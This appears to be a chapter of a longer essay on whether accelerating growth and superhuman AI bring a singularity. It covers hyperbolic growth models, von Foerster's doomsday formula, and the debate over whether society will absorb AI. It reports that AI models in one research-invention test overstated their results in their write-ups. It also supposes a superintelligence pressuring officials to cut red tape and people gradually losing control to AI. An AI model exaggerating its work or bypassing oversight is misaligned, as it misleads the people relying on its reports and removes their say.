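A trial doesn't help when the harm would happen only once or many years later. Suppose a superhuman system recommends a plan for a country's electricity grid and gives more reasons than anyone could review. Officials couldn't test the plan for thirty years before deciding whether to adopt it. They would have to judge it partly by whether the system had told them everything and what it was trying to achieve, and nobody can yet reliably determine either by looking inside the system.

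## Can accelerating growth reach a breaking point?

People could lose track of the world even if they could understand everything in it, because new results could arrive faster than people can read them. A mathematician who studied one of OpenAI's 706 October results each day would need almost two years to get through them.

Suppose a person can take in 100 new ideas a year, and their field currently produces 10. If the field's output doubles every decade, the person falls behind after about 33 years. Someone who can take in 200 ideas a year lasts ten years longer, so the timing of this kind of break depends on the person as well as on the growth. Hal Finney expected something similar in the 1998 email debate preserved by Finney and colleagues. He thought laboratories might produce ideas far faster than society could absorb them. He called the result "social shear", with some people pushing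 ahead while others hung back. Robin Hanson replied that people had always had far more ideas than they could use.

Hyperbolic growth has a breaking point of its own, at a date that anyone could calculate from the curve. It is rarer than exponential growth, the kind people usually have in mind, which has no such point.

### An exponential curve has no knee

Ray Kurzweil wrote that exponential growth starts out almost unnoticed and turns explosive beyond "the knee of the curve". The blog post *singularity is near* (2005) objects that exponential curves don't have knees. Take a quantity that doubles every ten years, x = 2^(t/10), and move it ten years along:

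2^((t + 10)/10) = 2 × 2^(t/10)

If a quantity doubles every ten years, shifting its growth curve ten years earlier doubles every height, so the new curve looks identical to the old one once you relabel the vertical axis. On any chart that ends today, the quantity gained half its height in the last ten years and seven eighths in the last thirty. The same was true of a chart drawn in 1900, so every generation sees a long flat past followed by a steep present.

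Kevin Kelly argued against the idea of a singularity in *The Singularity Is Always Near*, a 2006 post on his blog The Technium. One of Kurzweil's charts shows the gaps between major events in the history of life and technology shrinking, but it stops some decades before the present. When the blogger Kevin Drum extended the line to the present, the singularity seemed to be happening right then. Kelly adds that if Benjamin Franklin had plotted the same chart in 1800, the singularity would have seemed to be happening in 1800.

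In *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'* (2006), Kurzweil called Drum's extension of the chart "utterly invalid" because the chart's time axis is logarithmic. He was right. An axis marked 1,000,000 years ago, 1,000 years ago and 1 year ago never reaches "now", however far one extends it, so whoever draws the chart chooses the date at which the events pile up. The chart therefore can't support any particular date, and Kurzweil claimed only that it showed acceleration. Even the acceleration is less certain than it looks, because people know more about recent events and so list more of them.

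Kurzweil agreed with Kelly that an exponential curve looks the same everywhere, but replied that equal steps on it can have very unequal effects. When the Arpanet, the forerunner of the internet, grew from 10,000 nodes to 80,000, only a few thousand scientists took an interest. Ten years later it grew from 10 million to 80 million, also three doublings, and the consequences were far greater. The curve has no point where growth suddenly takes off, but the number of people in the world is limited, so a network can go from reaching few of them to reaching most of them only once. Kelly's argument therefore refutes predicted dates for the singularity that rely on the curve's shape, but not those that come from comparing the curve with something fixed, such as the capacity of a brain or the speed at which people read.

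Kelly also argued that nobody notices such a transition from inside. He imagines cavemen around a fire, one of whom announces that they are talking, while the others don't take him seriously. People may well have failed to notice language emerging, but it presumably took many generations, so no caveman lived long enough to compare life before and after it. By contrast, anyone over forty can remember life before the internet. Kelly's example shows that people can miss a slow change, but believers in the singularity expect a fast one.

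### A curve that does reach infinity

Under exponential growth a quantity rises by the same percentage every year. It becomes as large as you like but is finite on every date. Under hyperbolic growth the percentage itself rises in proportion to the quantity:

dx/dt = kx², which gives x = x₀ / (1 − kx₀t)

Here x₀ is the starting size and k is a constant. At t = 1/(kx₀), the bottom of the fraction reaches zero and x becomes infinite. If x₀ is 1 and k is 0.1, the quantity reaches 2 after 5 years, 4 after 7.5 and 8 after 8.75, and becomes infinite at year 10. Each doubling takes half of the time that remains. The date when x becomes infinite does not depend on how the axes are drawn.

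In November 1960 the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues at the University of Illinois, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, published such a date for the human population. Most animals multiply more slowly as they crowd together. The three authors supposed that people are different because they can communicate, so that a larger population forms a stronger coalition against nature and grows faster still. They fitted a formula to 24 estimates of world population covering nearly two thousand years:

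N = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

The paper was titled *Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026*. The day was von Foerster's birthday, and Joel Cohen, who studies populations at the Rockefeller University, told Gibbs (2026, *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*) that it was a joke. The calculated date, 2026.87, does fall in mid-November, but the margin of error was five and a half years either way, so any day from mid-2021 to mid-2032 was consistent with the calculation.

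| Year | People according to the formula | People counted |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 billion | 3.0 billion |
| 1974 | 3.5 billion | 4.0 billion |
| 1987 | 4.7 billion | 5.0 billion |
| 2000 | 6.9 billion | 6.1 billion |
| 2011 | 12 billion | 7.0 billion |
| 2020 | 27 billion | 7.8 billion |

The historian Alan MacEachern told Gibbs that the equation stayed relatively accurate until about 1993. That is true of total population but not of its growth rate. Actual population was above the formula's prediction in the 1970s and below it by 2000, and the two crossed around 1993. According to IBTimes UK's *End of the World Prediction*, yearly growth had already peaked at about 2.3% in 1963. In the formula, yearly growth is 0.99 divided by the number of years left until doomsday, which gives 1.5% in 1960, 3.7% in 2000 and 14% in 2020, when the real figure was about 1%. Six months before doomsday,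 the population would have had to double in three months, which is less time than a pregnancy takes.

Growth slowed because families became smaller, which IBTimes UK attributes to easier access to contraception, better education and more jobs for women, and the move to cities. Cohen says von Foerster "didn't allow for the possibility that people might choose to have fewer children". That is true of the formula but a little unfair to von Foerster and his co-authors, who wanted people to have fewer children and proposed a control mechanism, a "peoplo-stat", to cut the birth rate to about half. The birth rate is now less than half its 1960 level. Some governments used force, China's above all, but most of the fall came from couples choosing to have fewer children.

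### What a fitted date is worth

In *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions* (2025), the physicist Victor Yakovenko plots the inverse of the population, 1/N, against time. On this plot, hyperbolic growth is a straight line that reaches zero at the date of the singularity. From about 1700 to 2000 the line was nearly straight and pointed to 2030, so von Foerster's team had found a real pattern.

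Before 1700, however, the population followed a slower curve, which pointed to the year 3130. Yakovenko attributes the switch to the Industrial Revolution and fossil fuels. The 1960 paper claimed that Elizabeth I could have predicted doomsday to within 110 years. On Yakovenko's figures, she would more likely have missed by eleven centuries, because the conditions behind her data were about to change. They changed again in the 1960s. A date fitted to a growth curve holds only while the conditions that produce the curve stay the same, and a singularity is supposed to be a time when those conditions change.

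The infinite value at the critical date is not a forecast. An earlier physics paper, *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population*, finds that population and economic output have grown faster than exponentially and puts the critical date at 2052, give or take ten years. It interprets the singularity as a transition to "a qualitatively new behaviour". *When will androids outnumber humans?* (2026) derives von Foerster's curve as a weak-feedback approximation to a more general equation for growth with positive feedback. The approximation fails near the critical date because the feedback is strong there.

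Neither treatment shows what comes next. Yakovenko bends his curve to avoid the infinity and gets a peak of 8.23 billion people in 2030, followed by a decline. But his formula is roughly symmetrical about the date of the singularity, so it was bound to put the peak there. The United Nations' *WPP2024 Key Messages* (2024) gives a population of 8.2 billion in 2024 and projects a peak of about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s. The UN projection is the safer guide because it is based on births and deaths.

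### Benford's resistive term

Gregory Benford, a physicist and science fiction writer who took part in Hanson's symposium on Vinge, thought that adding "a simple resistive term" to the equation would remove any singularity, and that such a term always exists. He meant that nothing works perfectly, and that glitches and failures of power or support would interrupt any runaway growth.

The mathematics is less obliging than he suggests. Take the hyperbolic equation and subtract an ordinary drag, rx, that grows in step with x. If x starts above r/k, the push beats the drag and the curve still reaches infinity. The resistance has to grow faster than x², as in this example:

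dx/dt = 0.1x² − 0.0001x³

Here x can never pass 1,000. Starting from 1, it takes nine years to reach 10 and then only about one more to reach 500. Knowing that the curve would eventually level off would be little comfort to people living through the tenth year. Benford is surely right that no real quantity becomes infinite, but how much this matters depends on where growth starts to meet resistance. For population, that happened early, at a growth rate of little more than 2%.

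### Computers that design faster computers

The best-known hyperbolic argument about AI is a short piece of arithmetic that Eliezer Yudkowsky put in an essay of the 1990s, *Staring Into the Singularity*. He assumed that engineers double the speed of computers every two years, and that computers would reach human ability around 2035. Suppose that the computers then take over the engineering. They spend two years on the next doubling. Now they think twice as fast, so the following two years' worth of thinking takes them one year, and the one after that six months:

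2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years

If speed doubles after 2 years, again at 3 years and again at 3½, with each doubling taking half as long as the one before, it becomes infinite at four years. Hyperbolic growth, in which speed increases at a rate of k times its square, doubles at the same times when k = ¼ and the starting speed is 1.

Hanson disputed the assumption that more thinking produces proportionally faster progress. If the thinking of all humanity counts, hardware progress should have sped up as the population grew, but it had not, even though the population had tripled since 1930. If only the thinking of hardware designers counts, he doubted that doubling their number next year would halve the time hardware took to double in power again. He had also pointed out in the symposium that computers had been making engineers more capable for decades without speeding up Moore's law, the steady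 doubling in the power of chips, because the engineers' tasks had also become harder.

The dispute comes down to how much harder. Suppose each doubling takes f times as much thinking as the one before:

| f | Years for successive doublings | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2, 1, 0.5, … | Infinite speed after 4 years |
| 1.5 | 2, 1.5, 1.13, … | Infinite speed after 8 years |
| 2 | 2, 2, 2, … | Ordinary exponential growth, with no end date |
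| 3 | 2, 3, 4.5, … | Progress slows down |

Hanson's evidence suggests a figure of 2 or more, but it comes from a time when people still did most of the designing, and their thinking did not speed up with each new chip. In the same debate, Damien Sullivan said that engineers already used each chip to design the next. He could see why automating the rest of the job would continue exponential growth, but not why it would make growth explosive.

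Yudkowsky replied to Hanson within hours that the series was meant to illustrate positive feedback, and was neither a technical argument nor a plausible scenario. If anything, he thought it too cautious, because it left out nanotechnology, quantum computing and any improvement in the quality of thought. The speed of the process therefore has to be argued from evidence about f, which nobody had in 1998.

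### What would make a whole economy explode

Faster computers need not mean a faster economy. Hanson (1998), in *Is a singularity just around the corner?*, worked out what explosive growth would require. Consumption per person grows at a rate g that depends on s, the share of the world's capital that goes into making more capital, and on i, the share of an investment's benefit that the investor gets to keep. For people with ordinary attitudes to risk, his equations combine to give

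g = (sp − in) / (i − s)

where p is the yearly rate at which people discount the future (3%) and n is population growth (then 1.4%). He took i to be 50%. With s at 34%, his estimate for 1995, g is 2%. If s rose to 45%, g would be 13%, and at 49% it would be 77%. So explosive growth is possible in principle. But the equations also fix how good investments must be for people to save that much. At 2% growth the *worst* project that anyone bothers to fund returns about 10% a year to society as a whole. At 77% growth it must return about 160%.

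A single invention is unlikely to bring the fast mode of growth, because most products need many inputs and the slowest one limits the pace. Hanson gives the example of electricity, where most of the price covers delivery to the customer and would remain even if generation cost almost nothing. Similarly, if half the work of making something becomes a thousand times faster and the other half doesn't change, the whole job goes only about twice as fast. Extrapolating from past growth, Hanson thought all technologies together might bring the fast mode in about a century and a half.

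Quiggin (2026), in *The Singularity has been postponed*, thinks the same objection applies to current forecasts of AI-driven growth. In October the economist reprinted his 2005 review of Kurzweil's book, which had taken six weeks to reach him by sea, as long as his great-grandfather would have waited for a steamship. Meanwhile, he could download many other books in minutes. His subtitle puts superhuman AI twenty years away, which looks much too late after this year's AI results in mathematics, but his point about slow shipping doesn't depend on that forecast.

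But AI may not be just one more input. In *1960*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2019) treats von Foerster's curve as a loop in which more people have more ideas and the ideas support more people. The loop broke in the 1960s, when richer societies stopped using their wealth to have more children. AI might restore it, because if a laboratory could buy another thousand researchers the way it buys computers, growth would pay for researchers and researchers would produce growth, without anyone having more children. This could meet Hanson's condition, but only if the machines can also do the work in the slow half, such as running experiments, building power stations and driving lorries.

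### Is AI speeding up AI research?

AI research is where such a loop should show first, and in 2026 the companies began to publish figures. Anthropic estimated in September that its model Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. It based the estimate on ratings by its own models. The rise is very steep but not yet an explosion. Even if that 26% had taken no time and the rest had gone on as before, research would have moved only about 1.35 times as fast (1/0.74). Anthropic also reported in an October securities filing that each engineer was contributing over 45 times as much code per day as in 2024. But code is only one input to research, so this doesn't mean the company's models are improving 45 times as fast.

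Google DeepMind reported in October that it saw no significant speed-up in its own progress, according to Decrypt. AI wrote most of its production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute, and its internal index of capability had risen at a steady rate. Its Gemini 4 Argon model scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and organisational investment. Then, in an interview published on 29 November, the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, said recursive self-improvement, meaning AI helping to build its successors, was a major factor in its recent gains.

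Both could be true. If each advance is harder than the last, AI's help may be keeping the index on its old trend line, as in the third row of the table above. A lab in that position would see no acceleration but could still correctly say that it couldn't manage without AI. Things may also have changed between the report and the interview, or Kavukcuoglu may have been speaking loosely. The index is internal, so outsiders can't check whether equal gains have started to arrive at shorter intervals, which would distinguish hyperbolic growth from exponential growth.

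Epoch AI published a more direct test on 7 October. It asked two models to invent a training method as good as one that people had recently devised and the models had not seen. Using thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Two newer models did better but did not fully solve the task, and they had already seen the method, so their results are weak evidence about invention. The test covered only one method, and both of the first two models have successors. The models' write-ups overstated what they had achieved, which is perhaps more telling than the scores. People can correct for this while they read the reports, but in Yudkowsky's series each machine starts from the results the last one reported, so exaggerated results would waste time at every step.

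## Will society absorb superhuman AI as it absorbed earlier changes?

Even if AI research speeds up sharply, its results have to pass through companies, laws, buildings and habits before they change how people live. Some writers who expect very capable AI conclude that there will be no incomprehensible break. They expect society to absorb AI, so that the new capability becomes ordinary while institutions, jobs and habits adjust to it. Their argument runs roughly like this:

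1. Societies absorbed earlier leaps in technology, such as steam power, electricity and the internet.
2. A new capability changes the world only through people, capital and institutions, which change slowly.
3. People's expectations adjust, so whatever amazed them soon seems normal.
4. Superhuman AI will therefore be a threshold that people cross and get used to.

Society's adaptation to earlier leaps proves little by itself, because a pattern can end. The claim about slow institutions matters more because it gives a reason for the pattern to continue. The claim about expectations concerns only how change feels. The argument's best-known defenders rely on different parts of it.

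### A surge or a gentle singularity

The philosopher Max More made an early version of this argument in Hanson's 1998 symposium on Vinge. More was sure that people would one day build machines with human-level intelligence, but doubted that far greater intelligence would quickly follow. He argued that a very fast human-like mind would still have to run experiments and wait for the results, and that speed would not give it better ideas about intelligence. He noted that cognitive scientists, who already have human-level intelligence, had not yet used it to make people smarter.

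More also doubted that a superintelligence would transform the world overnight if one did appear. He argued that it would need money and the cooperation of people, companies and other machines, so it would mostly have to work at their pace. His evidence was that businesses had used computers for decades before their productivity visibly improved. He thought that a few superintelligences would make little difference, and that millions of very fast minds working together would bring swift improvements but no sudden break, which he called "a Surge, not a Singularity."

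Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, expects far more from AI and is just as calm. In his June 2025 essay *The Gentle Singularity*, he wrote that "we are past the event horizon" and that superintelligence was close, yet the world seemed much less strange than it should. He predicted that 2026 would probably bring systems capable of novel insights, and this year's mathematical results bear that out. He thinks intelligence and energy will become "wildly abundant" in the 2030s, while people go on loving their families and swimming in lakes.

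Altman expects society to adapt mainly because people soon get used to each advance and expect more. He says people were amazed when a program wrote a beautiful paragraph, and soon wondered when it would write a beautiful novel. "This is how the singularity goes: wonders become routine, and then table stakes," he writes, meaning that people come to treat them as the minimum. He accepts that whole classes of jobs will disappear, but he expects the world to become rich enough to consider policies it could never afford before. He also expects people to find new things to do, as they did after the Industrial Revolution. He says a subsistence farmer from a thousand years ago would think that many people today have fake jobs.

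Altman does not rely on slow institutions, and part of his forecast would remove some of the obstacles that slow them. He imagines people building the first million humanoid robots in the ordinary way, and those robots then mining minerals, driving lorries and running the factories that build more robots, chip plants and data centres. He gives no doubling time, but if the robots doubled in number every year, a million would become about a billion in ten years. Capital and labour would then no longer be scarce in the way More assumed.

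The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, criticizes Altman's essay almost line by line. He points out that people loved their families and swam in lakes in 1000 BC, so Altman's picture of an unchanged 2030s amounts to saying that people will still be alive. He also finds it unsurprising that the world does not yet look strange, because being close to building superintelligence changes little until somebody builds it. His most important objection is to the claim that people can adapt to almost anything. He argues that they cannot adapt to decapitation or to something that takes the resources they need to survive, and that they cannot compete with something sufficiently more capable than they are.

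Because Altman writes "almost," a single exception would not refute his claim, but superintelligence could be such an exception, and he gives no reason to think that it isn't. He does say that developers must first solve the alignment problem, which means reliably getting AI systems to pursue what people really want over the long term. His optimism therefore depends on a condition that he does not explain how to meet, as Mowshowitz complains.

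### AI as normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give the most detailed version of the argument in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, published in April 2025. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which transformed societies over decades. They distinguish four stages:

- **Invention:** researchers develop a new AI method.
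- **Innovation:** companies turn it into products.
- **Adoption:** a person or firm decides to use a product.
- **Diffusion:** use spreads through society, which may require new kinds of firms, laws and social norms.

Obstacles slow each stage. Hospitals, for example, tried a tool from the software company Epic that was supposed to detect sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. It did well in the company's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so the tests included information that would not be available when a doctor needed the warning. Mistakes like this make hospitals cautious, and regulators add further delays. In many other settings, nobody has written down the knowledge that a machine would need, so each organisation has to work out for itself how to use one.

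Narayanan and Kapoor say that these limits would hold even if AI methods improved arbitrarily fast. In Persuasion's 2026 interview *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn't All That Revolutionary*, host Yascha Mounk recalled a now famous Silicon Valley figure who pointed at a green field in 2017 and said that robots would be building skyscrapers there in eighteen months. That did not happen, although one failed prediction is slight evidence about the next. Mounk also objected that anything on the scale of electricity still seems rather abnormal. Narayanan answered that people should take AI very seriously.

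Narayanan and Kapoor, unlike Altman, think that "superintelligence", as usually imagined, is an incoherent idea. Like the critics of Vinge's goldfish comparison, they reject a single ranking of intelligence. They argue that AI's effects depend on power, the ability to change one's environment. Modern people have brains much like their ancestors', but they can alter the climate because they have better tools and knowledge. By this standard, modern people are already "superintelligent" compared with people without technology. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore think AI systems should be compared with people who use AI. In chess, speed matters so much that a person can hardly do better than copy the machine, but they expect few important tasks to be like chess. They predict, for example, that AI will not do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting elections or persuading people to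 act against their own interests.

The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes the claim that superintelligence is incoherent because intelligence has no single scale. It cites a half-serious paper by Garfinkel and colleagues that uses the same reasoning to argue that no machine can be larger than a human. Size has no single scale either, since a snake can be longer than a person but much thinner, yet a jumbo jet is still larger than a person. This is a good reply because a vague concept can have clear cases.

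Whether people with AI will keep up with AI alone is unsettled and depends on how many tasks resemble chess. Mowshowitz notes that teams of people and programs beat the best chess programs for a short time, until the people no longer added anything. If that happened with most tasks, the people in Narayanan and Kapoor's comparison of AI alone with people using AI would make no difference to the result.

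| | More, 1998 | Altman, 2025 | Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will there be a superintelligence? | Yes, but perhaps only decades or centuries after human-level AI | Yes, and soon | The idea is incoherent as people usually understand it |
| Why will society absorb AI? | Even a superintelligence must work with slower people and organisations | Change arrives bit by bit, and people adapt to almost anything | AI has its effects when people deploy it, and organisations change slowly |
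| How long will the largest changes take? | No date, but not days or weeks | Much of the change comes in the 2030s | Decades |

These versions conflict, so they can't simply be combined into a stronger case. If Altman is right about robots and superintelligence, Narayanan and Kapoor's reasons for expecting slow change become much weaker, and if change is as slow as they expect, his predictions for the 2030s will not come true.

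### How the "normal technology" view has changed

In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, published in September 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor explained that "normal" does not mean mundane or predictable. They restated their view as a claim about causes, arguing that benefits and harms come from deploying AI, not from developing it, so people have many chances to influence the result. They also argued that an AI system cannot remove many of the limits on its power by improving its own design, because those limits lie outside the system. In a footnote, they conceded more clearly than before that the whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI achieves recursive self-improvement.

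By July 2026 the condition had moved into the main argument. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a keynote at a machine-learning conference in Seoul, Narayanan (2026) said the framework is correct "unless and until" a discontinuity occurs, such as one caused by recursive self-improvement. He still denied that any laboratory achievement would suddenly put everyone out of work. The pair had made the same claim in May 2025 in "AGI is not a milestone", which the newsletter's index page, *At a glance*, summarizes as saying that no capability threshold will lead to sudden impacts.

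The most recent statement, *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026), announced a non-profit research organisation on 10 November 2026 to study what slows AI's effects on society. The three still expect human and organisational change to set the pace, but write that adapting to advanced AI will require "dramatic institutional change". The 2025 essay had said that controlling AI would not require drastic policies. The two statements are compatible, because one concerns control and the other adaptation, but the newer one makes absorption sound less automatic and more like a large job that people might fail to do.

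### Factories and electric motors

The usual evidence for slow absorption is the history of electric power. Narayanan and Kapoor cite the economist Paul David, who found that for nearly forty years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power stations in 1882, generators were common but the productivity gains were hard to find in economic statistics. Factory owners who installed electric power in their existing buildings saved little. The gains came when they redesigned whole factories around production lines, hired and trained people differently, and gave workers more freedom to decide how to do their jobs. Nobody knew the best layout beforehand, so firms in many industries had to experiment.

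The slow adoption of electricity is strong evidence that a powerful technology can be available for a long time before it changes much, but weaker evidence that every technology will take as long. Much of the delay came from working out how to use electricity, and AI might help people work out how to use AI.

The average speed of adoption can also be misleading, because the fastest firms may matter most. Suppose that 95 of 100 companies take thirty years to reorganise around AI and five take one year. The average is more than 28 years, but the five might take over the market long before the others finish. The AI Futures Project similarly objects that Narayanan and Kapoor look at the most cautious users, such as hospitals, while the most aggressive ones determine how fast change happens. It thinks three groups of users matter most: AI companies, governments and the military. AI companies are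 already eager to use their own models, and few rules slow them down. Narayanan and Kapoor leave military AI out of their analysis because it involves secret capabilities and unusual pressures, so their history of factories and hospitals is weak evidence about how quickly the military will adopt AI.

The AI Futures Project agrees that AI's help with research will increase without a jump, but argues that a continuous change may still be too fast to cope with. It compares this to Mount Everest, where the height changes continuously but the slopes are still too dangerous to ski down sensibly.

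### The workers who waited

The change in jobs after the Industrial Revolution, Altman's example of successful adaptation, took longer than his essay suggests. The economic historian Robert Allen found that in Britain output per worker grew during the first half of the nineteenth century while real wages stagnated and the rate of profit doubled. Wages grew in step with output only after the middle of the century, so someone who began work at ten in 1800 could have spent a whole working life waiting for the benefits. Allen called the period of stagnant wages "Engels' pause", after Friedrich Engels, who described the conditions of workers in Manchester in the 1840s.

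The benefits never reached some workers. IMF (2025) describes how demand for hand-loom weavers grew at first and their wages rose. Later, power looms took over weaving as well, and the remaining hand-loom weavers worked up to eighteen hours a day for collapsing wages.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) shows a similar rise and fall in a simplified model of AI, which follows simulations by the economists Korinek and Suh. As machines take over a growing share of tasks until none are left, wages rise at first and then collapse before the last task is automated. While many steps still require people, cheap machines can make human work more valuable. When only a few steps are left, too many workers compete for them. So rising wages in the early years of AI would not show that workers were safe, any more than the weavers' good years did.

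British workers as a whole did recover, and their descendants became far richer than people were in 1800. Society absorbed the change in that sense, but it took several generations, so people who are told that society will adapt to superhuman AI may reasonably ask whether they will live to see it.

### Societies that met a stronger one

Societies do not always recover. The Beothuk of Newfoundland got much of their food from the coast, including salmon, seals and seabirds, but European settlers gradually cut them off from it. Hunger, violence and tuberculosis destroyed the group, and its last known member, Shanawdithit, died in 1829. Mowshowitz has cases like this in mind when he says that people cannot adapt to losing the resources they need to live.

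The Māori of New Zealand adapted quickly. By the 1850s they owned flour mills and trading ships and were selling wheat and potatoes to the settlers in Auckland. But by the early twentieth century they had lost most of their land through sales, war and confiscation. Their skill with the new technology did not stop a more powerful society from taking control of what they owned.

Kulveit and colleagues draw a less violent comparison with many Indigenous peoples in North America today. Their artists have better tools than ever, their knowledge spreads further through digital media, and their nations are more closely connected. Yet they have relatively little influence in the states where they live. The researchers think human culture might likewise flourish while AI systems produce and select most of what people see.

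These examples are imperfect because settlers wanted land, while an AI system may want nothing. But they weaken one common defence of the view that society will absorb superhuman AI. The colonists were no more intelligent than the Beothuk or the Māori. They had more people, more weapons and larger organisations, and in many places they carried diseases to which they had some resistance. Their much greater power was enough without greater intelligence, and Narayanan and Kapoor say people should focus on power.

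The list of changes that societies absorbed is also biased, because survivors write it. Suppose ten societies each meet a stronger one and only three recover. A historian in one of the three will find that her society came through every crisis. Her record is accurate, but the chance of recovery was only 30%. The bias is worse for a danger that could kill everyone, because nobody would be left to record the failure.

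Defenders of absorption can fairly reply that this bias does not affect every case. Electricity did not destroy most of the societies that adopted it, so its history does not come only from lucky survivors. Historians can also study societies that collapsed, since their neighbours often left records. The history of general technologies is therefore good evidence about technologies that people use as tools, but much weaker evidence about meeting a more powerful party that can act on its own.

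### Who does the adapting?

In every earlier change, humans were the most intelligent ones involved. When a machine took over one task, people moved to another that it could not do. Kulveit and colleagues, drawing on the economists Korinek and Stiglitz, argue that earlier machines automated narrow tasks, such as weaving, while AI might compete with people at nearly all mental work. A calculator does arithmetic but cannot decide when arithmetic would help, while AI systems can increasingly do both. Mowshowitz adds that AI would then take any new jobs too, except those that are valuable only when a human does them.

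Narayanan and Kapoor reply that which tasks are valuable keeps changing. Once machines do something cheaply, its value falls, and people move to work machines can't yet do. Before the Industrial Revolution, most jobs involved manual labour, which machines have since largely taken over. Narayanan and Kapoor expect more and more human work to consist of telling AI systems what to do and checking them. This works as long as people remain better than AI at some of that supervision, which is the point in dispute.

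Altman replies that people care about other people and not much about machines. Chess supports him, since people still watch human players even though programs are far stronger. But people need to buy food and energy as well as human company. Two singers who pay each other for concerts cannot buy bread unless someone with bread wants to hear them sing, or the government taxes the machines' owners and shares out the money. A preference for human work may keep people busy without giving them much bargaining power.

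*AI is not normal technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, argues that they are wrong to infer from AI's gradual effects that it is like earlier technologies. A slow change can still be a new kind of change. Farming spread over thousands of years, yet a hunter-gatherer would have found little familiar in the cities it eventually made possible.

The strongest objection to the argument is that AI might speed up the slow parts itself. Factory owners would not have needed decades to discover the production line if a consultant could have shown it to them in 1882. A sufficiently capable AI might design the new factory, write the training manual and fill in the permit applications. The AI Futures Project suggests that a superintelligence could even influence officials to cut red tape.

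Narayanan and Kapoor answer that some knowledge requires experiments on people or organisations, and that societies will not and should not let companies run such experiments without limits. Self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop, they say, because companies could not let unsafe cars practise freely on public roads. The AI Futures Project replies that a teenager learns to drive in a few months, so development was slow partly because the cars' programs learned inefficiently, and later systems might need much less practice.

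Both sides are probably right about different delays. Better reasoning could shorten a delay that comes from not knowing how to reorganise. It could not make a five-year study of a drug's effects finish in one year, though it might reduce the number of drugs that need such a study. Some delays exist because people want them, as when a law requires a public hearing before anyone builds a power station. An AI system could help remove that delay only by persuading people to give up the hearing or by acting without it, so change would be faster because people had less say over it.

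### Getting used to something and adapting to it

Altman writes that after some initial shock, most of us are "pretty used to" living with AI. But Mowshowitz thinks people are used to it mainly in the sense that they ignore most of what it can do. In his view, they are busy, so they adopt a few easy uses and then treat those as normal.

Narayanan and Kapoor find that feelings can also make change seem faster than it is. In their guide, they say they first dismissed the impression that AI is spreading like a tsunami as a bias, then changed their minds. Someone who bought a home computer in the 1990s had often already tried the internet at work, and at first it was slow and expensive enough that people used it sparingly. Now a company releases a new AI feature to everyone at once, and people must keep deciding whether to use it. They feel rushed even if their working lives change slowly.

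Two older technologies show that people's comfort with a technology can be a poor guide to its safety. Drivers got used to leaded petrol within a few years of its introduction in the 1920s, but it went on damaging children's brains for decades, until governments banned it. Many passengers are still afraid of flying, although airlines and regulators have made it one of the safest ways to travel.

People get used to a change when it no longer surprises them, which may take only time. They adapt to it when those it harmed have another way to live and somebody can notice and correct what goes wrong. Altman's evidence that wonders become routine supports only the claim that people get used to change. A country may need twenty years to write good laws about a machine that a person can stop marvelling at in a week.

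People can get used to something without understanding it. Most people rely on phones that they could not explain, though they could find an engineer who can. If a superintelligence ran a city for reasons its residents could not follow, they might still go to work and think of their lives as ordinary. Society could therefore absorb a change that it finds incomprehensible. Kulveit and colleagues make an unpleasant comparison to cattle on an industrial farm, which live inside a system that feeds and houses them but which they neither understand nor influence.

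### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues think that people could lose control of society without any AI system seizing it. They argue that institutions serve people partly because people influence them deliberately, by voting and choosing what to buy, and partly because institutions need people. Companies need workers and customers. States need taxpayers, soldiers and willing officials, which gives even dictators a reason to educate their citizens and avoid provoking them too far. In the United States, workers have received about 60% of national income for over a century, and consumers account for about 70% of spending.

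If AI replaced human labour, institutions would need people less and have less reason to serve them. A company that insisted on human approval for every decision would lose business to one that did not. A government funded by taxes on AI companies would have less reason to listen to its voters. Each loss of human influence would make others more likely, because richer companies could spend more on influencing laws and public opinion, which would help them grow richer still. Ordinary competition would create this pressure even without a hostile AI or a sudden jump in ability.

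Prosperity could hide the change. In an invented example, an economy grows from 100 to 1,000 while the share that households spend falls from 70% to 10%. Households then spend 100 instead of 70, which makes them more than 40% richer, but the other 900 goes to purposes they did not choose. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. Under absolute disempowerment, the worse case, AI companies and systems would outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until some people could not afford necessities, even in a very rich world.

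Narayanan and Kapoor agree that a person who must approve every AI decision ends up either rubber-stamping or losing to a less careful competitor. But they point to other forms of control, such as audits, continuous monitoring and circuit breakers that stop a system automatically when it crosses a limit. They expect companies to pay for these because poorly controlled AI makes too many mistakes to be profitable. That incentive gives people much less protection from AI that works well for its owner at everyone else's expense than from AI that works badly, and it weakens as systems make fewer mistakes.

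Gradual scenarios also have a weakness, which *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out. They assume that AI keeps advancing without interruption while people gradually lose power. People who lose their livelihoods often strike, riot or vote for someone who promises to stop the change, and English textile workers smashed machines in the 1810s. Kulveit and colleagues expect the combined pressure of markets, politics and culture to make resistance difficult, but their argument is about incentives, and no society has yet lived through what it describes.

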